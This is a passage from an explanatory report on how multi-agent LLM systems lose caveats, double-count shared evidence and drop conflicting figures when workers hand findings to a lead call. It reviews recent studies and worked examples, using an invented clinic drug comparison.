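Often the workers share only part of their evidence. If the rest is independent, the lead call can combine their odds as follows:

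combined odds = (odds from first report × odds from second report) ÷ odds from the shared evidence.

Suppose the cost worker also found a separate study with a likelihood ratio of 2. The cost worker's evidence then supports odds of 6 to 1, and the relapse worker's supports 3 to 1. The combined odds are 3 × 6 ÷ 3, which is 6 to 1, or 86%. Without dividing by 3, they would be 18 to 1, or 95%.

Reports from one source can also have correlated errors without being copies, for example when two workers read a figure from the same unclear graph. If *m* equally reliable reports have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth *m* ÷ [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)] independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth about 1.9 independent ones. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that the formula is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution with equal variances and correlations.

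*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether models can do this arithmetic. Each problem had six yes-or-no reports from two sources, and the prompt explained how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical copies as about 2.9 independent reports.

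Simply telling a model to count each source once can make it discard good evidence. This happened with Opus and Sol when reports from the same source were independent, and their root-mean-square error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies but harmed it when they were independent. For the clinic, two findings from one trial may deserve separate weight if they concern different things, such as relapse and dizziness.

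The lead call first has to notice that the source is shared. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* that a model can recognize this and still count the source twice. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the initial evidence was the main report of the STRIVE trial. GPT-5.5 then received either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE. When asked directly which of the two was independent, it chose ARISE in all ten calls. But in separate calls, when asked to assess the combined evidence, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration all five times.

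The same thing happened with two other treatments, although GPT-5.5 did recognize exact repeats. In two further cases, Krishna and colleagues labeled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. In both cases, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four calls in five to none, and it still credited the independent trial. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B still made the error every time. The experiment covers only a few hand-picked cases, and it measures whether the model marks a paper as independent, not how far its confidence rises.

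The Cochrane Handbook for systematic reviews of medical research calls for reviewers to link all reports of the same study. The clinic's lead call could do the same if both workers passed on the trial's registration number. If one worker writes "a recent trial" and the other writes "clinical evidence", the lead call cannot link them to the same trial.

### Workers who disagree

Suppose the cost worker relied on a different trial, which enrolled people over 75 and found no difference in relapse. The lead call then has one report of an 8-point benefit and one of no benefit. It might write that B reduces relapse by "about 4 points", or give the 8 points and leave out the other trial.

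Averaging two trials is reasonable when they measure the same effect and differ by chance. Here the effect may depend on age, in which case 4 points is wrong for both groups. Reporting the disagreement would be more useful, because the clinic would ask how the trials differed and could then find the age limit that the relapse worker left out.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured how often systems report such conflicts. They took 11 legal tasks in which agents review a company's documents for warning signs, and planted 73 conflicts by changing a figure, such as annual revenue, in some documents but not in others. On the same budget, they compared a single agent, a lead agent that could delegate, and a lead agent that had to delegate all the reading to workers with separate sets of documents. The table averages two runs with each of three models: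 GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Share of planted conflicts | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both figures appeared in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

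When the agents were required to delegate, they found more of the conflicting figures but reported fewer of the conflicts. The largest loss came when workers passed their findings to the lead. A worker with only one revenue figure has nothing to compare it with, so telling workers to pass on conflicting information, as Anthropic does, wouldn't help.

When one worker had read both conflicting figures, required delegation flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, required delegation flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for a single agent. Among conflicts where both figures reached the lead, it flagged 72.2% when one worker had supplied both, but only 17.1% when they came from separate workers. The 17.1% rate is based on only about 35 cases, which may have been harder for other reasons.

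These rates may not carry over to research questions or to stronger models. The conflicts were all numerical, the models were smaller, and the lead was not allowed to open the documents when delegation was required. The single agent also missed most of the conflicts, so isolation is only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues didn't record how often a report gave a value between the two conflicting figures. Most final reports did not contain both figures, so they probably tended to give one or omit both.

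Other studies find the same weakness but don't give a comparable rate. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a wrong answer to tasks that agents could otherwise solve, and found that the agents often failed to check it against the underlying records. Yu, Tang and colleagues found an ignored contradiction in 10 reports and an overused source in 23, but these counts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the 100 questions involved conflicting sources.

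Delegation didn't always lower the share of conflicts flagged. When delegation was optional, Claude Haiku 5.5 used workers in every run, but the lead could also open the documents itself. In this setup, it flagged 30.1% of the conflicts, compared with 15.8% when it worked alone and 17.8% when the lead had to rely on its workers' reports.

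## Methods for carrying qualifications across a handoff

A lead call that can open the source documents depends less on its workers' reports. But if it reads everything the workers read, there is little point in having workers, so most proposals attach something to the short report: more free text, labeled fields, a pointer to the worker's record, or part of the model's internal state.

| What travels with the finding | Qualifications it can hold | What it costs | How it fails |
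|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Anything the worker notices and puts into words | A few more sentences to read at every handoff | The worker leaves the qualification out, or a later call rewords it |
| Structured fields | Whatever the designer made a field for | A longer report, and a form that suits the task | The form has no field for the qualification that matters, or the worker fills a field with a guess |
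| A pointer to the record | Everything in the record, including limits nobody has noticed yet | Storage, and a second reading whenever a call follows the pointer | The receiving call never opens the record, or finds the wrong version |
| Internal state | The model's own doubt, even if it never wrote it down | Access to the model's internals, and a receiver that can use them | People can't read it, and other models may not be able to use it |

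### The relapse report as a structured record

A system can combine several of these methods. For example, the relapse worker in the invented clinic story could have sent the following record, which ends with a pointer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In one trial, fewer patients relapsed on drug B (18%) than on drug A (26%) |
| Certainty | Low. The 95% interval runs from 19 points in B's favor to 3 against, and a smaller trial found no difference |
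| Population | 212 adults, all under 65 |
| Funding | The maker of drug B |
| Source passage | "Drug B may reduce relapse in adults under 65." |
| Support status | The worker copied the figures from the abstract and did not check them against the results |
| Not searched | Every database but one; the worker stopped after two trials |
| Record | The saved text of both trials, and the worker's search log |

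The completed form takes about a hundred words instead of eight, still far fewer than forty pages. The lead call now has "under 65" and "over 75" in the same context. The worker didn't have to know why age mattered, because the form had a field for the population. Gaps are also easier to notice, since an empty funding field shows that something is missing. If a free-text report doesn't mention funding, the lead can't tell whether the worker looked for it.

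The form still covers only what its designer anticipated, so it has no field for the monthly blood tests that could make drug B too expensive. The office-software task that went wrong earlier had the same problem, since its form had a field for the due date but none for the original phrase "next Friday".

The source passage gives some protection against this. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) used HiddenBench, the set of group decisions in which each agent has some private facts. When a small Qwen model received another agent's sentence about a fact instead of the original sentence, its accuracy fell by 35 to 51 points. A neutral paraphrase lowered it by at most 2 points, so rewording did little harm by itself. The damage came when senders added a verdict, reversed a hazard or mixed in evidence about another option. Between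 59% and 73% of the sentences came from an agent that was backing a wrong answer at the time. A program that copies the passage directly from the source would avoid these distortions, although the worker would still choose which passage to copy.

### Five calls with and without a record

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested structured records on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that are labeled as neither supported nor contradicted by Wikipedia. Each claim went through five calls in a row, each with a fresh context and instructions to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one.

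In the plain-text version, a call received only the previous call's text. In the structured version, it received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return all of these. No call received new evidence. Cao and Dou ran one chain for each of five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one mixed chain that used all five in a fixed order. They ran every claim three times.

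A classifier then compared each output with the original claim. If each implied the other, the output counted as a match. The table shows the results after the fifth call.

| Compared with the original, the fifth output | Same model, plain text | Same model, record | Mixed chain, plain text | Mixed chain, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched it | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Added to it | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
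| Kept only part of it | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted it | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Lost it | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

In the mixed plain-text chain, the largest drop came at the fourth call, where Mistral reduced the share of matches from 79.27% to 41.60%. Mistral always made the fourth call, so the experiment can't show whether another model would have done better there.

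Much of the improvement probably comes from copying. In the mixed chain with records, all the outputs of the first three calls matched the original, and their average distance from it in meaning was 0.000, which suggests that the models returned the claim almost word for word. Copying was easy because the input already had the claim in its own field, and FEVER claims are single sentences that don't need shortening. A relapse worker, by contrast, has to condense forty pages before it has a claim to copy.

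Copying would be even less impressive if every call had received the original claim. Cao and Dou write that each call received "the claim" without specifying which version, but their results suggest that it was the previous call's. In the mixed chain, 4.20% of outputs from Mistral and 4.27% from Granite, the next model, no longer matched the original. If Granite had received the original, there would be no obvious reason for its rate to be so close to Mistral's, since three other models had copied every claim successfully. The same-model chains also got slightly worse with each call, from 98.07% to 96.95%, as expected if changes accumulated. The transmission history might still have included earlier wordings.

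The record may also have helped by separating the claim from the verdict on it. A model that must write a "verified" summary of a claim without any evidence may add its own judgment, and 9.99% of the first plain-text outputs in the same-model chains contradicted the claim. A separate field for support status lets the model leave the claim unchanged. Cao and Dou did not test the fields separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

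The provenance fields were less stable than the claims. In the same-model chains, between 84.32% and 93.57% of outputs returned all the provenance information correctly, depending on the stage, but each output was compared only with what that call had received. The share of chains that kept the fields complete throughout could therefore be as low as 52%, if different chains failed at each stage, or as high as 84%, if the same chains failed each time. In the mixed chain, the rate was 64.60% for Mistral and 99.93% for Granite, which came next. Granite was checked only against what Mistral passed on, so its higher rate doesn't mean that it restored what Mistral had lost.

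The framework does not verify or block claims, so it would preserve a false claim as faithfully as a true one. All the test claims had the same status, so the experiment can't show whether the models would keep supported and unsupported claims apart, or whether a call that had to make a decision would give the unsupported ones less weight.

### Coding agents that take over unfinished work

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, gave the receiving agent a real job to finish. A Qwen agent began 75 programming tasks, and the researchers interrupted it after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 half-finished repositories, because some runs never reached the last point. A second agent then took over each repository under four conditions:

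- It received the repository and the original task, but no history.
- It also received the raw trace, a log of everything the first agent had done and observed.
- Instead of the trace, it received free notes that a model had written from the log.
- Instead of the trace, it received structured notes. A program filled in fields such as the changed files and the latest test result, and a model filled in others, including remaining uncertainty and what might need to be undone.

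The table shows how many tasks the second agent solved and, in brackets, the median number of actions and tool results it needed.

| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository only | 46.4% (99) | 42.5% (49) | 34.3% (175) |
| Raw trace | 52.5% (41) | 49.2% (21) | 49.2% (73) |
| Free notes | 51.4% (53) | 44.2% (33) | 43.6% (123) |
| Structured notes | 50.8% (55) | 43.6% (39) | 44.8% (125) |

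Giving the second agent any kind of history reduced total input tokens by 42 to 63%, not counting the tokens used to write the notes. Each of the three models solved the most tasks with the raw trace, but the trace made the opening prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of notes. The notes raised the solved rate significantly only for Devstral, and structured notes were no better overall than free text.

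Individual cases suggest why. In one, only the agent with structured notes succeeded. Its notes identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the first agent's partial fix. In another, the structured notes didn't make clear whether the tests had passed, and the agent using them failed while agents with free notes or the trace succeeded. KC and Budathoki ran each case only once per condition, so either result could be luck. They also found that some short notes omitted an important warning, and that some agents relied too heavily on the first agent's interpretation even though they were prompted to treat it as history, not fact.

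A programming agent can often recover from a missing qualification by running the tests again. The clinic's lead call can't rerun the trial, so it depends more on what the report contains.

It is important to compare a handoff with no history, because a better handoff may still not help. *After the Fix* (2026) gave agents a summary of how an earlier task had been completed. In one of its three settings, adding the actual actions and observations to the summary raised the success rate from 40% to 52%. But agents given no history succeeded 47% of the time, which was not clearly worse.

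### Saving the record and passing a pointer

In its 2025 article on Claude's Research feature, Anthropic recommends that subagents save some kinds of output to external storage and pass "lightweight references" back to the coordinator. The coordinator then doesn't copy the work into its own messages, so it uses fewer tokens and can't reword the work on the way. Anthropic considers this particularly suitable for code, reports and data visualizations. The article does not test the practice.

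*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a mathematical research system that takes the idea further. Its subagents exchange structured files, and the orchestrator decides which subagent gets each file without reading the contents. This keeps the wording intact, but such an orchestrator could not notice that a trial's participants are younger than the clinic's patients. Another call would have to read both the trial and the clinic's question to catch that.

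A middle course is to give the lead a short entry linked to the full material. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents publish compact entries that link to files. Any agent can expand an entry and read selected files without lengthening the other agents' contexts.

The main weakness of a pointer is that the receiving call has to decide to open the record. Salle and colleagues told coding agents where to find their earlier context, and the agents did no better. Liu removed most of the loss from repeated summaries by putting the record directly into the writer's context, so the writer didn't have to decide whether to open it but had much more to read. For the clinic, a pointer would work best alongside the structured record, because an entry such as "all under 65" gives the lead a reason to open the trial that "Drug B cuts relapse by 8 percentage points" does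 not.

A pointer can also lead to the wrong text, or to none, if another agent has overwritten the file or the system has deleted it to save space. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) tests a design that checks which task the file belongs to, its version, and its digest (a short code computed from the contents) against a trusted list. The system keeps the file until both intended readers have confirmed they are finished. A matching digest shows that the file hasn't changed, but not that it supports the claim.

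### Passing on the model's internal state

None of these methods helps with a doubt that the worker never wrote down. Shi and colleagues, who described how a near-tie and a confident choice can produce the same report, propose sending the doubt in another form. A model's internal activity while it writes an answer is a long list of numbers, and part of that activity reflects how settled the answer is. They call this part *latent uncertainty* and suggest three ways to attach it to a handoff:

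- A small classifier turns the internal activity into a risk score. This is the easiest version to use, but it reduces the doubt to one number again.
- The system encodes the doubt as a few vectors and adds them to the receiving model's input.
- The system passes part of the internal activity directly to the receiving model. This keeps the most information, but the two models have to be compatible.

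To identify the uncertain questions in their web-search experiment, they had Qwen-1.5B answer each of 600 questions 20 times. They grouped the answers to each question by meaning and calculated the *semantic entropy*,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of attempts in group *i*. If all 20 answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If all 20 differ, it reaches its maximum of log 20. A question with high entropy counted as uncertain.

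Simple classifiers could predict this label from the model's internal activity, and did so more accurately from later layers. The questions' official difficulty barely helped predict it, since the model was uncertain about 78% of easy questions, 82% of medium ones and 77% of hard ones.

As described earlier, the component that had to detect uncertain cases did best when it received the internal state (89.3% accuracy, against 79.2% with a description in words). About 79% of the questions were uncertain by the strict definition behind the difficulty figures. If the same definition applied here, a program that called every answer uncertain would have done as well as the component did with the description, and only the internal state would have clearly beaten that baseline.

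The component only detected uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show that a lead call would reach better conclusions with this information. A relapse worker could also misread the trial the same way 20 times, which would give an entropy of zero even though the answer was wrong. The worker's internal uncertainty wouldn't reveal the age limit either, because the worker could have no uncertainty about the relapse figures and no reason to connect them with patients over 75.

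Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work when the developer can't access a model's internals or when the sender and receiver are different models. The developer could still rerun the worker and tally its answers. In this experiment, the classifiers' target was the spread of the worker's 20 answers, so passing on that spread would have conveyed the label perfectly, but it would have required generating 20 answers instead of one.

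### Whether the receiving call uses a qualification

Suppose the lead call receives the qualification that the trial's patients were "all under 65" and still recommends drug B without comment. The qualification has survived the handoff but had no effect. If the lead withdraws the recommendation instead, the qualification has changed the output, but this is an improvement only if the trial is a poor guide for older patients. A lead that withdrew every recommendation with a qualification attached would be more cautious but no better at telling good evidence from bad. Evaluations therefore need to measure separately whether qualifications survive, whether they change the output, whether those changes are correct, and how cautious the lead is overall.

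Information sometimes survives a handoff without the receiving model using it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) notes that the receiving model may repeat an operation even when the message correctly records it as complete.

An agent seems to influence later agents more when it gives reasons. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, had chains of three agents judge whether Taiwanese officials should be recalled, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only the first agent saw a set of ten comments, most of which favored recall. When it passed on its verdict, confidence and reasons, the later agents ended up 0.097 further toward recall than their own reading of the evidence implied. The shift was 0.067 with the reasons alone and 0.021 with the verdict and confidence alone. A qualification may therefore have more effect when it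 is explained than when it is given as a bare rating, but explanations may also increase the effect of the sender's bias. The study can't measure accuracy because these questions have no agreed right answer.

Receivers may be right to ignore bare confidence ratings. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with whether they were correct. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that, for two of its three models, all the agents gave the same rating in more than half of the teams. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) found that giving agents confidence estimates before a vote changed little in their votes or the outcomes. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tries to fix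 both problems by training agents to state their confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others. For the clinic, the interval and the size of the trial are more useful than a confidence rating the worker makes up.

Passing more explanation along with an answer can change many of the recipient's conclusions while barely affecting accuracy. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) paired two runs of a small Qwen model on medical exam questions that one run had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. One run then received the other's answer, with or without the full reasoning, and could revise its own answer.

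| What the receiving run had | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other answer only | 38.8% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| The other answer with its reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% | 61.2% |
| The same, with a structured checking procedure | 56.9% | 67.2% | 62.1% |

Passing on the reasoning made the receiver much more likely to adopt the other answer, whether or not it was correct. The checking procedure made the receiver more cautious again. Neither change in the average is large enough to rule out chance. Reporting only the first column would have suggested that passing on the reasoning doubled the benefit of communication.

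The clearest gains in accuracy come from reporting the limits of a search. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an archive's research assistant whose search tool returned at most 20 documents. For the year 1920, the tool's message began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Jeffries rewrote such messages to state what the tool had left out and gave both versions to three models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how often their answers contained a claim the search did not support.

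| What the original message left out | Original message | Rewritten message |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the text was never searched | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was cut short | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| A number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

With the rewritten message, the models could give the true total of 4,772, which made their answers more accurate as well as more cautious. Jeffries also wrote 30 false answers in the first three categories and had three models check each one. All three accepted every answer when they had the original message and rejected every answer when they had the rewritten one. A checker that receives the same incomplete text as the worker cannot discover what is missing. The clinic's "not searched" field has the same weakness, because the worker can fill it in correctly only if its search tool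 reports its own limits.

Some of the effect may come from instructions in the rewritten messages, such as the one telling the model not to say that a term was absent from the document. Every rewritten message also described a real limitation, so the experiment can't show whether the models would become too cautious when a search was complete. The last row shows that a label isn't always enough. Users had asked for the number of a scanned page, and the models kept giving them the document number even when the message labeled it as a document number. Jeffries recommends having software reject the wrong kind of number.

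A warning is less useful if it contains no information about the claim itself. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) had Claude Opus 5 look up an item's color code in a stored record and allowed it to decline to answer. The code was wrong in 24 trials and right in 12, and the model had no way to tell which from its context. In one version, the record had ten extra fields, including a support status of "unchecked".

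| | Plain record | Record marked "unchecked" |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong code from the record | 14 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gave the right code from the record | 11 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Declined to answer | 11 of 36 | 18 of 36 |

The right and wrong records looked the same to the model, so the mark can't have made it reject the right ones in particular. It was presumably chance that the marked records led to eight fewer correct answers but no fewer errors, so it is safer to combine the two rows. The model used the code in 25 of 36 plain records and 18 of 36 marked ones, a difference that could also be chance. Even if the effect is real, a mark like this can only make the model use fewer records, without helping it choose the correct ones.

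Accuracy was much higher in a separate run in which Bronder gave the model a tool that returned the correct code. The model used the tool in all 144 trials and answered every one correctly, including the 96 in which the context contained a wrong code. The tool was free to use and always right, while ways of checking research findings are rarely both. Still, the clinic's lead call could do something similar if the relapse record marked the figures as unchecked and included a way to open the trial.
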